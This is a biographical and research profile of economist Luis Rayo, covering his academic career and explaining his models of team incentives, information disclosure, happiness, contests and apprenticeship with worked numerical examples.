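# Luis Rayo: career, research and path to writing on AI

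## Education, academic posts and field

Luis Rayo is an economic theorist and the Erwin P. Nemmers Professor of Strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management in Illinois. He works on contract theory, the study of agreements between parties who have different interests, different information or limited power to enforce promises. He first published on AI in 2025, when he and Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), applied to it a theory of apprenticeship they had developed years before. In that theory, a novice who has no money does useful work for an expert at low pay in exchange for training. If AI can do the same work, the novice has less to offer in return, so the expert has less reason to teach. The argument bears on the future of entry-level jobs, and it led people interested in AI to read his work.

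### Education and posts

Rayo took his bachelor's and master's degrees in economics in 1998 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, and his doctorate at Stanford in 2002. His official biography, Kellogg School of Management's *Luis Rayo*, gives these dates, as does a profile that the University of Utah's business school printed when he was new there, David Eccles School of Business' *Eccles School Noteworthy New Professors* (2015). Neither gives the title of his dissertation or the names of his advisers. The best clue to what he worked on as a student is Rayo's *Relational Team Incentives and Ownership* (2002), a paper in UCLA's economic theory workshop series dated 4 April 2002. It may have been part of the dissertation, but no record connects the two. Rayo's *Relational Incentives and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2007), published in the *Review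 of Economic Studies*, has a similar title and probably developed from the 2002 paper.

From Stanford he went to the University of Chicago's business school, now called Booth, where he stayed from 2002 to 2009. The David Eccles School of Business lists him as an associate professor for all seven years, but new PhDs normally start as assistant professors, so this is more likely the rank he left with. He spent the summers of 2003, 2004, 2007 and 2008 in Mexico as a visiting scholar at ITAM and its economic research center, and he chaired ITAM's economics department in the autumn of 2009. He still gave Booth as his address on a 1 May 2009 draft of *Optimal Information Disclosure*, written with Ilya Segal of Stanford, so he appears to have left Chicago between May and the autumn.

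The records for the next two years are incomplete and seem to conflict. According to his University of Utah profile, he joined the faculty in 2014, and the profile's only entry for the period between ITAM and LSE is an affiliation, from 2011, with a research group on neuroeconomics (the use of neuroscience to study economic decisions). But the participant lists for the annual winter conference of Utah's David Eccles School of Business, kept in its *Conference Archives*, include "Luis Rayo, University of Utah" in February 2010, when he was the discussant for a paper on performance and turnover in partnerships, and again in March 2012. The 2011 list is a copy of the 2006 one, so it doesn't show his affiliation that year.

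Rayo received Utah's Professional MBA Teaching Award in 2012, according to the Kellogg School of Management. The award implies that he taught classes there, while a conference list might only give a visitor's temporary address. Most likely, Rayo moved to Utah around the start of 2010, left for LSE in 2012 and returned in 2014, and the 2015 profile counted only his second arrival. His title during the first stay is unknown, as is whether the post was permanent or visiting. His publications don't settle this, since his entry in EconBiz, a German catalogue of economics literature, has 47 items between 1998 and 2026, many of them discussion papers, but none from 2011 or 2012.

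The later record is firmer. Rayo was Professor of Management at LSE from 2012 to 2014, in a department where Garicano also held a post, as LSE's *Professor Luis Garicano* confirms. In 2013 he became a research fellow in the industrial organization program of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, and he is still a fellow. At Utah, from 2014, he was Professor of Finance, but his endowed chair was in microeconomic theory and business economics.

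No source gives the date of his move to Kellogg, but the addresses on his papers place it between April 2018 and April 2019. A November 2017 draft of Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo's *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives his address as Utah. The participant list in David Eccles School of Business' *2018 Conference* also places him there in March 2018, though the organizers had last updated the page in December. The draft of Fudenberg and Rayo's *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2018) is stronger evidence, because it is dated 22 April and gives a Utah address. By April 2019 his drafts gave a Northwestern address. American universities tend to start appointments in late summer or autumn, so autumn 2018 is a reasonable guess.

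He has also chaired Kellogg's Strategy Department, though the school does not say when. His visiting professorship at MIT's Sloan School of Management is also undated. His 2015 Utah profile lists even individual summers at ITAM but does not mention MIT, which suggests he visited later. Drew Fudenberg, his co-author on the apprenticeship paper, was at MIT, and the two finished their first draft in May 2017. Rayo may have visited around then, but they could have written the paper without working in the same place.

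### Awards and teaching

Most of Rayo's awards are for teaching. After the 2012 prize at Utah, he won the Brady Teaching Award and the Executive MBA Teaching Award there in 2015. Kellogg gave him its Ned Smith Research Mentorship Award in 2021 and its Sidney J. Levy Teaching Award in 2024. The *American Economic Review* (in 2011 and 2017) and the *Review of Economic Studies* (in 2014) recognized him for refereeing, which is judging other economists' submissions before publication.

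*The Washington Post*, *The New Yorker*, *Bloomberg Businessweek* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education* had all cited his research by 2015, well before he wrote on AI. Utah published this list that year, and Kellogg uses the same one today.

His Kellogg page lists courses ranging from an introduction to research for first-year doctoral students to a class on strategy in technology markets. Strategy and Organization, the course closest to his own research, covers how a company attracts the right employees, motivates them and gets its units to work together. Its topics include pay, promotion, markets inside the firm and behavioral obstacles to these goals.

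### The field and its basic terms

That course is a fair introduction to *organizational economics*, the study of how firms and other organizations work internally, including who makes which decisions, how they pay and promote people, and which jobs they keep in-house. For example, the owner of two cafés may have to decide whether to let each manager set the opening hours. The managers know their neighborhoods better than the owner, but a manager may prefer to close early, and the owner would bear the loss. Organizational economists study when the managers' local knowledge is worth that risk.

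*Contract theory* supplies much of the method. The theorist writes down what each party wants, what each knows and which promises a court or anyone else can enforce, then looks for the best agreement that both would accept and have an interest in carrying out. A homeowner who hires a builder faces a simple version of this problem. Under a fixed price the builder gains by cutting corners, while under an hourly rate the builder gains by taking longer. A sensible contract might combine a fixed price with a payment held back until an inspector approves the work, and the theory is meant to work out how large that payment should be.

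Rayo's other specialty, information economics, overlaps with this. It studies how people behave when some know more than others, and how much the better informed choose to reveal. The Chicago draft with Segal belongs to this field. One of its examples is a search engine company deciding how much to tell users about an advertisement's relevance before they choose whether to click.

*Moral hazard* is the problem of motivating someone whose effort nobody can observe directly. Suppose two friends run a food stall and split the takings equally. One of them could get up an hour earlier to prepare, which would bring in another $20, and she would give up the sleep for anything above $15. Her half of the extra takings is only $10, so she stays in bed, and together the friends are $5 worse off than if she had got up. Her partner can't simply pay her for the hour, because he is asleep and can't see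 whether she works it, and bad weather could also explain a poor day's takings.

Anyone who receives a share *s* of the output will make an extra effort only if *s* times the value it adds exceeds the burden of making it. Both friends would make every worthwhile effort only if each received the whole output, which is impossible. Giving her the whole stall would get her out of bed, but her friend would have no reason to work.

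One way around this is a *relational contract*, an agreement that both sides keep because they value their future relationship, not because a court enforces it. Suppose a bakery owner promises her assistant $1,000 after a good Christmas season but puts nothing in writing. She can judge the quality of his work, but neither of them could prove it in court. Breaking her promise would save her $1,000 once, but if he then stopped trying, she would lose, say, $300 of profit every year from then on. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those losses are worth $300 divided by 0.10, or $3,000 today, so she pays him.

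The owner can credibly promise a bonus *B* only if *B* is no larger than π/*r*, where π is the yearly profit she would lose by cheating and *r* is the interest rate. In the example, any promise up to $3,000 is believable. If the assistant learns that she plans to close the shop in January, π falls to zero, and he should not believe any promise.

Rayo's work on teams combines profit shares with relational contracts. In his 2007 article, he asks how the best division of shares depends on how well people can observe effort and how much their future dealings matter. Ten years later, Garicano and colleagues considered teams whose members also hold private information that the team needs. They found that the team can reach the best possible outcome when that information is about how output is produced, and not about how burdensome anyone finds the effort. Some members take shares of the output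 and pay performance bonuses to their peers in proportion to those shares, so a member with 60 percent of the output also pays 60 percent of the bonuses. A firm with a single owner who pays all the bonuses is a special case.

The last term, *general training*, means training in skills that are useful to other employers as well as the one that provides it. A cook who learns to make sauces can use the skill in any restaurant, while knowing one restaurant's ordering software is useful mainly there. If a restaurant pays for general training and hopes to recover the cost by paying the trained cook less than the cook is worth, a competitor can offer the full amount and hire the cook away, so the cook has to pay for the training. The idea goes back to Gary Becker, the Nobel laureate who was later one of Rayo's co-authors, and Fudenberg and Rayo start from Becker's 1964 book.

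They add that a young cook seldom has the money to pay for training, cannot borrow it and can leave at any time. The cook can offer labor instead. At Le Gavroche, a London restaurant they describe, young cooks spent more than seven years working their way up from the jobs nobody wanted to running a kitchen. Adam Smith described the same exchange in eighteenth-century apprenticeships, writing that those who could not give the master money gave time. A promise to stay and repay the chef after training would be worth little, since a fully trained cook has nothing more to gain by staying. The chef therefore has to be repaid while there is still something left to teach.

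## Research on incentives, information and happiness

Apart from apprenticeships, Rayo has mainly studied teams, the disclosure of information, happiness and contests. In each case, someone has limited means of getting other people to act in a certain way, such as a promise, a piece of information or a fixed prize.

### Who should own a team's profits

Rayo's 2007 article on teams examined profit shares combined with promised bonuses. He found that the best division of the shares depends on how visible effort is and how much the future matters, and ranges from spreading them widely to giving them all to one person.

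The two friends with the food stall show why the future matters. Getting up early costs either of them $15 and brings in $20, and suppose each can now see whether the other has done it. If one friend owns the whole stall, she has enough reason to get up early herself, but she must promise the other a $15 bonus to do the same. After paying it, she gains $5 a day from his early start, so she will keep her promise only if she expects at least three more days of business. If they split the takings equally, each already gets $10 from getting up early and needs a bonus of only $5 from the other. Each gains $5 a day from cooperating, so the promise is believable if they expect just one more day of business.

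Splitting ownership therefore works better when the stall may soon close. But if the friends can't see each other's effort, no bonus can depend on it, and single ownership is better because at least the owner will get up to work. Small changes in the setting can reverse the ranking, which helps explain why Rayo found such a wide range.

A member who holds enough of the shares can also take over all the promises, judging who deserves a bonus and paying it. Rayo calls this member an "endogenously chosen principal". In his model, the members of a team may do best by making one of themselves the boss, whereas many models of the firm start with a boss already in place.

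### Baits and switches

In their 2010 paper, Rayo and Segal asked how much a well-informed sender should reveal to someone who will use the information to make a choice. The sender has a "prospect", such as an advertisement, with a given profitability for the sender and relevance to the receiver. The receiver sees only the sender's signal, estimates the prospect's relevance from it, and accepts if that estimate exceeds the cost of accepting.

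Suppose a website shows two ads equally often. A click on the first earns the site $1 and is worth 90 cents to the user, while a click on the second earns $5 and is worth 10 cents. Users value the time a click takes at anywhere from nothing to $1, with every amount equally likely, so 90 percent of them click on an ad they expect to be worth 90 cents. If the site labels the ads honestly, its average profit per ad shown is half of 0.9 × $1 plus half of 0.1 × $5, or 70 cents. If it gives both the same label, users expect a click to be worth 50 cents, so half of them click and the average profit is half of 0.5 × $1 plus half of 0.5 × $5, or $1.50.

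Rayo and Segal call the relevant but unprofitable ad the "bait" and the profitable but less relevant one the "switch". Users in the example know that the label covers both ads and judge its average value correctly. Even so, their average gain per ad, after the cost of their time, falls from about 20 cents to 12.5 cents, because some now click on the less relevant ad and others skip the relevant one.

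With two equally common ads, the site's gain from pooling them is −¼(π₁ − π₂)(v₁ − v₂), where π is the profit from a click and *v* is its value to the user. The gain is positive only when the more profitable ad is less valuable to the user. If the $5 ad were also the one worth 90 cents to the user, pooling would cut the site's average profit from $2.30 to $1.50. Rayo and Segal therefore found that a sender with many prospects usually does best by hiding some differences between them and revealing others. Economists often cite their paper alongside a 2011 article by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow as a starting point for *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of how to influence people's choices by deciding what they will learn.

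### Happiness as a measuring tool

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) argued that happiness is a tool for ranking choices, and that people judge how well they are doing against their own past and their neighbors because these comparisons make the tool more accurate.

In an April 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker compare evolution to an employer and a forager to its employee. The employer can't say which tree to climb, because the forager knows the surroundings better, but it can reward a good harvest with good feelings. The argument needs two limits. The brain can produce only so much pleasure or misery, and people can't rank two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. If pleasure had no maximum, every extra piece of fruit could feel so good that no difference would be too small to notice. Any feeling that grew with the harvest would lead to the right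 choice if people could perceive differences in happiness perfectly.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the forager notices only differences of at least 0.05. One route yields an average of 50 pieces of fruit a day and another yields 52, and the daily yield on each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, her average happiness on the two routes differs by only 0.02, so she can't tell which is better. Now suppose her happiness is 1 whenever she gathers more than 51 pieces and 0 otherwise. She is then happy on about 58 percent of days on the better route and 42 percent on the worse one, a difference of about 0.16 in average happiness, which is well above the 0.05 she can notice.

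The general result has the same form. If *f*(*y*) is the likelihood of a harvest *y* under the best choice and *g*(*y*) its likelihood under a slightly worse one, the best happiness function *V* maximizes

∫ *V*(*y*)[*f*(*y*) − *g*(*y*)] d*y*, with *V* between 0 and 1.

The solution sets *V* to 1 wherever *f* is larger than *g* and to 0 everywhere else. As perception becomes finer, the point where *V* jumps from 0 to 1 moves to the harvest that the best choice would produce on average.

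A step that never moved would soon be useless. In a rich season, when the two routes yield 80 and 82, a forager with a step at 51 would be happy every day on either of them. The benchmark has to follow the best available forecast, and both her own past harvests and those of her peers help to predict what she should achieve. When her own conditions carry over from one day to the next and everyone also shares some common luck, Rayo and Becker get this rule:

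benchmark today = own harvest yesterday + peers' average today − peers' average yesterday.

If she gathered 10 pieces yesterday and her peers' average rose from 12 yesterday to 15 today, her benchmark today is 13. She is unhappy with 12, even though that is more than she gathered yesterday. If she gathers 12 again tomorrow and her peers stay at 15, her benchmark falls to 12 and she is content. People in this model get used to their neighbors' success as well as their own, so they are less unhappy about a neighbor who has always been richer than about one who has just overtaken them.

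Since the benchmark adjusts for everything predictable, only surprises affect happiness, and their effect soon fades. Psychologists and economists had already noticed a similar pattern. *Hedonic Capital*, a paper about it, gives examples such as people who recover their spirits after a disability and lottery winners who end up little happier.

The theory also bears on a forecast by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that within a century living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about fifteen hours a week. Pecchi and Piga point out in *Revisiting Keynes* that growth has if anything been faster than he expected, but people still work long hours. Their 2008 collection includes a chapter by Becker and Rayo (2008), *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run*. The happiness model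 suggests that if the benchmark rises with income, people never reach the point of having enough, which may be one reason they still work so much.

This is unlikely to be the whole answer. Richard Freeman, a labor economist who also wrote for the collection, notes that employed Americans work 30 percent more hours a year than employed people in France and Germany. An evolved trait shared by workers in all three countries can't explain that difference. Some rivalry may not depend on feelings. *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision* (Harford, 2015) observes that people who just want a good school and a job nearby must outbid one another for a limited number of houses.

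Evolutionary explanations of this kind also face a general objection, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made famous in 1979. Showing that a trait would be useful doesn't show that natural selection produced it for that use, since it could be a by-product of something else. People might get used to wealth simply because nerves respond less to any constant stimulus. Rayo and Becker acknowledge that evolution can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, but reply that selection in their model has only one possible end point. That holds only if selection acted on happiness in the way they model, which their reply doesn't show. Confirming their more unusual prediction would be better evidence. They predict that, for a given level of peers' income today, people are happier if those peers were already rich in the past. A by-product theory gives no obvious reason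 to expect that.

If Rayo and Becker are right, happiness is a questionable measure of how well people's lives are going. Burnham and Phelan think natural selection shaped emotions only to steer behavior toward reproduction, so in *Biological welfare economics* (2023) they criticize economists for judging a society by its members' reported happiness.

### Contests and the timing of feedback

Rayo's more recent work with Jeffrey Ely and George Georgiadis, both at Northwestern, combines incentives and information. It began with *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (2022, in print 2023), which they wrote with Sina Khorasani. The paper examines how a contest organizer who can see successes but not effort can get the most effort out of a fixed prize. The organizer chooses when the contest ends, how to divide the prize and what to tell contestants along the way.

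They first found a limit on how much effort a prize can draw from contestants. Nobody will enter a contest if they value the effort it takes at more than their average winnings, so a $10,000 prize can draw at most 200 hours of work in total from people who value their time at $50 an hour. A contest reaches this limit if it always pays out the whole prize and contestants' average winnings only just compensate them for their effort.

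Suppose two contestants each succeed on average once in 150 hours of work. Reserving $5,000 for each would fail, because an hour's work would earn only $33 on average. If the whole prize goes to whoever succeeds first, an hour's work earns $67 on average and both will work, but together they average only 150 hours before someone wins. The other 50 hours' worth of prize money is profit for the contestants.

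One of the designs Ely and colleagues found does better. The organizer runs the contest in rounds of fixed length and tells contestants at once about their own success, but says nothing about their rival's until the round ends. The prize is then divided equally among those who succeeded. If nobody succeeded, a new round begins. In this example the right length is about 104 hours, which gives each contestant an even chance of success in a round. Anyone who succeeds then has an even chance of keeping the whole prize and an even chance of getting half, so a success is worth $7,500 on average and an hour's work earns exactly $50. The contest yields the full 200 hours. If contestants could see that their rival had succeeded, they would stop working.

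Running a contest can be costly, so the organizer may also want to keep it short. In the fastest designs that still reach the ceiling, a set number of successes starts a countdown, during which the other contestants have a last chance to succeed. Netflix did something similar when it offered a prize for improving the predictions of one of its algorithms by 10 percent. The first success started a final 30-day period. Netflix never used the winning algorithm and combined two weaker entries instead, which suggests that an organizer can benefit from the efforts of contestants who don't win.

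In those contests, people always know when they themselves have succeeded. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) showed in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* that an employer with a single worker may prefer to hide even this from the worker. Workers who don't know they have already met the target keep working, so the employer gets more effort. But they know their next hour may be wasted, so they need a larger reward.

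A February 2024 version by Ely and colleagues gives formulas for both cases. A worker with the same $50 cost and the same rate of success needs a $7,500 bonus if the employer announces success immediately, and $15,000 if the employer stays silent for 104 hours. Silence also costs more the later it comes. A larger reward late in the job tempts the worker to put off effort, so the employer must raise all the earlier rewards too, an effect Ely and colleagues call "backward compounding". In the example, each extra hour of work that the employer gains through silence costs about $100 at the start and $150 by hour 104. An employer who valued an hour at $120 would do best to stay silent for about the first 50 hours and then report success as soon as it happened.

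They compare this with professional firms that keep new associates uncertain about their performance. The comparison is only suggestive, since the paper is theoretical and its model assumes that the employer can commit in advance to a feedback policy.

*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, May 2026) returns to contests with the same early period without feedback. It covers cases where there are too few contestants for competition to remove all their gains, and where success may become less likely the longer someone has tried. The best contest works like a weighted raffle. In the first phase, everyone works without feedback, and a success earns one ticket. In the second, the organizer tells people as soon as they succeed, and a success earns only a fraction of a ticket. If that fraction is one half, and two people succeed early and one succeeds late, their chances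 of winning are 40, 40 and 20 percent. A smaller prize is enough in the second phase because people who succeed can also stop working. The organizer doesn't need to hold an actual raffle. For example, a law firm might favor associates who brought in a client early, then choose among them according to needs the associates couldn't have predicted.

### A common method

These papers cover different subjects but are related. In their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker point out that their happiness function is also the best bonus scheme for a worker whose effort the employer can't see. The limits on what the brain can feel correspond to limits on what an employer can pay or take away.

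Rayo and his co-authors usually begin with a small model in which people face one serious obstacle, such as being unable to enforce a promise, observe effort or tell two similar options apart. They then look for the exact arrangement that does best despite it, often by working out the most that anyone could achieve and constructing a scheme that reaches it. Their precise results depend on strong assumptions. For instance, the 104-hour round is right only for two identical contestants with a constant chance of success. The reasons behind that result, such as why a rival's success should stay secret for a while, are more likely to apply to real contests than the number itself. Rayo used the same method to study apprenticeship.

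## The theory of apprenticeship and the work with Luis Garicano

Luis Garicano studies how organizations use knowledge, especially why firms reserve their experts for problems nobody else can solve. In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey that research and connect it to wage inequality, the growth of firms and international trade.

Garicano taught at Chicago's business school before moving to LSE in the late 2000s. Rayo joined the school in 2002, so they were probably colleagues there for about five years. Both were later at LSE, the address they give in their first discussion paper on apprenticeship, dated 23 April 2013.

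Garicano and Rayo wrote *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, a paper on the market for advice, with William Fuchs, a specialist in contracts and bargaining. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2015. A plumber who hires a specialist to help with a difficult boiler can't easily tell how much the specialist knows, and the specialist can't tell in advance how hard the job is. The three found that separate deals for each question work badly, because people of middling knowledge, who ought to work alone, enter the market too. An agreement made beforehand works better if it resembles a firm, in which the specialist owns the output and pays the others according to results.

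*Why Organizations Fail*, a survey by Garicano and Rayo in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (2016), combines simple models with real cases. It divides failures into those where people don't want to do what the organization needs and those where they lack the information to do it. Their theory of apprenticeship began as a 2013 discussion paper, *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, which the *American Economic Review* published under the same title in 2017.

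### Becker's training problem

Because a rival can hire away anyone a firm has trained, Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, for instance by accepting low wages while they learned. If a furniture workshop spends $50,000 teaching a novice to produce $60,000 of work a year instead of $20,000, the training pays for itself in less than two years.

But this novice can't pay for the training through low wages, because two years of output at $20,000 a year would not cover the cost, even if the novice could live on nothing. Borrowing is also hard, since a bank can't repossess a skill as it could a house. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Rayo gave the example of a famous chef who might want $5 million to close her restaurant and train one person.

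Firms do provide general training, however. Economists had mostly explained this by imperfections in the labor market. If rivals can't see how well a firm has trained a worker, for example, they won't offer the worker's full value. Garicano and Rayo explained it without such imperfections. In their theory, the expert teaches gradually, and the novice gives the expert the output that earlier lessons made possible in return for each new lesson. The novice stays because there is more to learn.

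### The 1/e rule

A simplified version of the model shows how slowly the expert will teach. Knowledge runs from 0 to 1, and someone with knowledge *X* produces *X* a year, whether working for the expert or alone. Teaching is free and can be instant. The expert and the novice both discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. The novice works without pay for *T* years, then leaves with full knowledge.

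A novice who leaves early, at time *t*, will produce *X*(*t*) a year from then on, which is worth *X*(*t*)/*r*. A novice who stays earns nothing for the remaining *T* − *t* years and 1 a year after that, which is worth e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*))/*r*. So the novice stays only if

*X*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)).

A more knowledgeable novice produces more for the expert, so the expert teaches right up to this limit. Output then grows at rate *r*, which exactly offsets the discounting, and every year of the apprenticeship is worth the same e^(−*rT*) to the expert at the start. The total profit is

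∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)) d*t* = *T* e^(−*rT*).

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free labor but makes each year less productive, because a novice who must wait longer for full knowledge will leave unless the expert teaches less at every earlier date. The derivative of the profit is e^(−*rT*)(1 − *rT*), so profit is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. The novice therefore starts with e^(−1), or about 37 percent, of full knowledge. This result, the 1/e rule, holds for any discount rate.

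At a rate of 5 percent, training lasts 20 years, and at 10 percent it lasts 10 years. Since teaching is free and instant in this model, the efficient length is zero. The table shows the value of different training lengths at 5 percent, measured in years of a fully trained person's output.

| Length of training | Novice's starting knowledge | Value to expert | Value to novice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
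| None | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 years | 78% | 3.9 | 15.6 | 19.5 |
| 10 years | 61% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| 20 years | 37% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| 30 years | 22% | 6.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 |

The expert's preferred length wastes about 26 percent of the total value.

The original model gives nearly the same answer. Garicano and Rayo divide time into periods and find that the expert's profit is (*T* − 1)δ^(*T*−1), where δ is the present value of a dollar due one period later. The first period doesn't count because the novice has not yet earned anything to hand over. With yearly periods and an interest rate of exactly 5 percent, the expert's profit is highest with either 20 or 21 years of the novice's output.

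They also prove what the simplified version assumes, that the expert pays no wages during training and eventually teaches everything. If the novice were paid a dollar during training, the expert could withhold it and teach a little sooner in return. The novice would be no worse off, and the expert would gain from the extra output. The 37 percent in their rule refers to output, so if the first lessons are the most useful, the novice may begin with much less than 37 percent of the expert's knowledge.

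Twenty years is longer than almost any real apprenticeship. Those that Adam Smith criticized usually lasted seven, and the sushi chef Jiro Ono takes about ten to train someone. In the model, a seven-year apprenticeship would require a discount rate of about 14 percent. A young person who can't borrow may well be that impatient, but the expert would have to be equally impatient. The model's prediction that training will be too slow is more believable than its prediction of the exact length.

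Garicano and Rayo acknowledge that the 2013 paper's evidence for slow training is anecdotal. They describe consulting firms that move juniors between different kinds of projects, partly so that none becomes good enough at one thing to go into business alone. They also describe law firms whose associates spend their time changing the dates on documents.

### Cash, competition and promises

The model assumes that the novice has no money, but a little money would not change the training. In the 5 percent example, the knowledge the expert gives away at the start is worth 7.4 years of full output. A novice with savings below that amount will give them all to the expert to begin. Only savings above that amount shorten the apprenticeship. Fudenberg and Rayo note that very small student loans may therefore benefit only the expert.

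Competition between experts can change this. Garicano and Rayo consider a market with equal numbers of experts and novices, where several outcomes are possible. The best outcome for novices is one where experts teach everything at once and earn nothing. In the best outcome for experts, even small savings speed up the training, at least when teaching takes no more than two periods.

An enforceable promise to repay would solve the problem, because the expert could teach everything immediately and collect afterward. Training is also shorter when part of the skill is useful only with the expert's equipment or brand. If a novice who leaves can produce only a fraction λ of what they would produce with the expert, training lasts λ/*r* in the simplified model. When λ is one half and *r* is 5 percent, that is ten years instead of 20, but the expert keeps collecting half the output after training ends.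 A certificate that only the expert can grant has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Rayo warn that a more valuable certificate may hurt the novice, who learns faster but has to stay longer afterward to earn it.

A promise that looks enforceable may not be, as the French food company Danone found with Wahaha, a Chinese drinks maker that wanted to learn its technology. The two companies formed a joint venture in 1996. By 2007 Wahaha could make the drinks by itself, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel business. Danone owned 51 percent of the venture but lost repeatedly in Chinese courts, and in 2009 it settled for $300 million. Garicano and Rayo argue that Danone should have kept control of the trademarks from the start, so that Wahaha would have lost more by leaving.

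### Minimum wages and time limits

In their 2017 article, Garicano and Rayo found that a minimum wage increases total welfare. In the simplified model, a wage *w* makes staying more attractive, so the expert can teach more without losing the novice. Knowledge at time *t* becomes *w* + (1 − *w*)e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)). If the wage is 20 percent of full output and *r* is 5 percent, training still takes 20 years, but the novice starts with 49 percent of full knowledge instead of 37 percent. The expert's value falls from 7.4 to 5.9 years of output, while the novice's rises from 7.4 to 9.9.

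They also considered limiting the length of apprenticeships and found that any limit below 1/*r* raises the total. In the table, the expert loses 1.3 years of output under a ten-year limit and the novice gains 4.8.

Both results depend on teaching costing the expert little. If it cost the equivalent of 6.5 years of output, the expert would still take on a novice for 20 years but would refuse under a ten-year limit, and the novice would learn nothing.

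Some earlier economists had recommended longer apprenticeships, with a subsidy for each one completed, because they worried that trainees would leave too soon. England tried part of this in 2012, when it raised the minimum length in many industries. *The longer the better*, a study of the reform, found that the number of people starting apprenticeships in those industries fell by 13 to 33 percent and that drop-out rates rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The study shows that rules about length can affect whether training happens at all, though it doesn't test a maximum length.

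### Overwork and menial tasks

In the 2017 model, working is no burden to the novice. Fudenberg and Rayo added the burden of effort and divided the work into skilled tasks, which the novice does better with more knowledge, and menial tasks, for which training makes no difference. They found that the expert teaches too slowly and also demands too much work, and that the overwork is worst at the beginning.

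Suppose *r* is 10 percent, the expert demands extra work only on menial tasks, and an hour of that work produces $20. Extra work is efficient only while the novice values an hour of lost rest at $20 or less. But after *t* years, the expert demands work until the novice values the last hour of lost rest at $20/(*rt*), unless the novice first reaches the limit of what anyone can do. That value is $40 after five years, $25 after eight, and $20 only when the apprenticeship ends after ten.

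The expert overworks the novice less over time because late overwork requires holding back knowledge for longer. The prospect of long hours in year eight makes staying less attractive throughout the first eight years, so the expert must hold back knowledge during all of them to keep the novice from leaving. Long hours in the first year affect only that year. Menial work also declines as the novice learns, because skilled work becomes a better use of the time. If the expert also demands too much skilled work, the apprenticeship is shorter than 1/*r*.

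Rayo had a similar experience as an undergraduate, when he worked for a professor he called his hero. He told Kellogg Insight that he spent much of the time looking for typos and was "very happy to do that", since he was learning from the professor in return. In all these models, novices exchange their labor for training, which is why Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) could extend them to machines that do the same work.

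The examples Fudenberg and Rayo collected mostly fit the theory. Apprentice woodcarvers might sweep floors and light the stove for a year or two before anyone let them sharpen a tool. Beginners in New York nail salons paid a fee of $100 or $200, then worked for weeks or months without wages, washing towels and sweeping up clippings. Schwartz and colleagues reported in 1992 that surgical residents, who are doctors in training, spent about 98 hours a week in the hospital, 20 of them on menial tasks. Their hours fell with seniority, as predicted, but only from about 100 in the first year to 95 for the most senior.

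Another possible explanation is that employers use hard work to find out who is good. Rayo answers that a test of ability would use difficult tasks, not menial ones. That is a fair point about intelligence, but dull work might be a good test of persistence. Fudenberg and Rayo also acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why professional firms pay novices fairly well, or why so many novices leave before they finish. A theory in which firms gradually learn who is worth keeping explains both.

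Adding effort to the model changes the policy advice. A limit on the length of training alone may lead the expert to demand even more work, and a limit on hours alone may lead to longer training. In 2003 the body that accredits American residency programs limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week, and it later approved a trial that extended family medicine residencies from three years to four. Rayo sees the longer residencies as the kind of response the model predicts. But the trial's supporters said that shorter hours had left too little time for teaching, which would be a reason to extend training even if hospitals did not want to exploit residents.

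Fudenberg and Rayo recommend limiting both novices' hours and the length of their training. When novices work more than fully trained people throughout their apprenticeship, as medical residents seem to, a regulator can increase total value by reducing their hours to the fully trained level and forbidding any increase in the length of training.

### Learning by doing

In the 2017 and 2019 models, an expert could pass on all their knowledge instantly. Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021), in *Working to learn*, limited how fast a novice can learn and made that limit depend on how hard the novice works. The expert can still choose to teach more slowly. *Working to learn* also assumes that novices prefer a steady income to one that arrives mostly at the end.

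The best contract now has two phases. At first the novice learns as fast as possible and earns a constant wage, which may be more than the novice produces. Later the expert slows the teaching to just enough to keep the novice from leaving, and wages gradually rise to the level of a fully trained person's output.

The slow phase can help the novice. Suppose a novice produces $15,000 in the first year and needs $25,000 to live on. The expert can pay the difference, in effect lending the novice $10,000, but no court will make the novice repay it. The expert can recover the money later by paying less than the novice produces, as long as there is something left to teach. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the slow phase remains even in the contract that is best for the novice and leaves the expert no profit. In the earlier models, strong competition between experts would make apprenticeships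 vanishingly short, so a long one suggested that the expert had market power. In this model, a long apprenticeship may only mean that the novice needed an income while learning.

This is closer to many real arrangements. German apprentices generally earn a living wage from the start, and many Irish craft apprentices more than double their earnings in about four years. Doctoral students often take intensive courses first and do more grading and laboratory work later. But these patterns motivated the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

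Fudenberg and colleagues changed the policy advice again by showing that a regulator can bring about any efficient contract that both sides would accept by setting a minimum wage and maximum hours for each stage of training. The regulator doesn't need to limit the length of the apprenticeship, because an expert who has to pay well wants the novice to become productive quickly. Wages and hours are also easier to check than how much someone has learned. But to set them exactly right, the regulator would need to know how fast novices could learn, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

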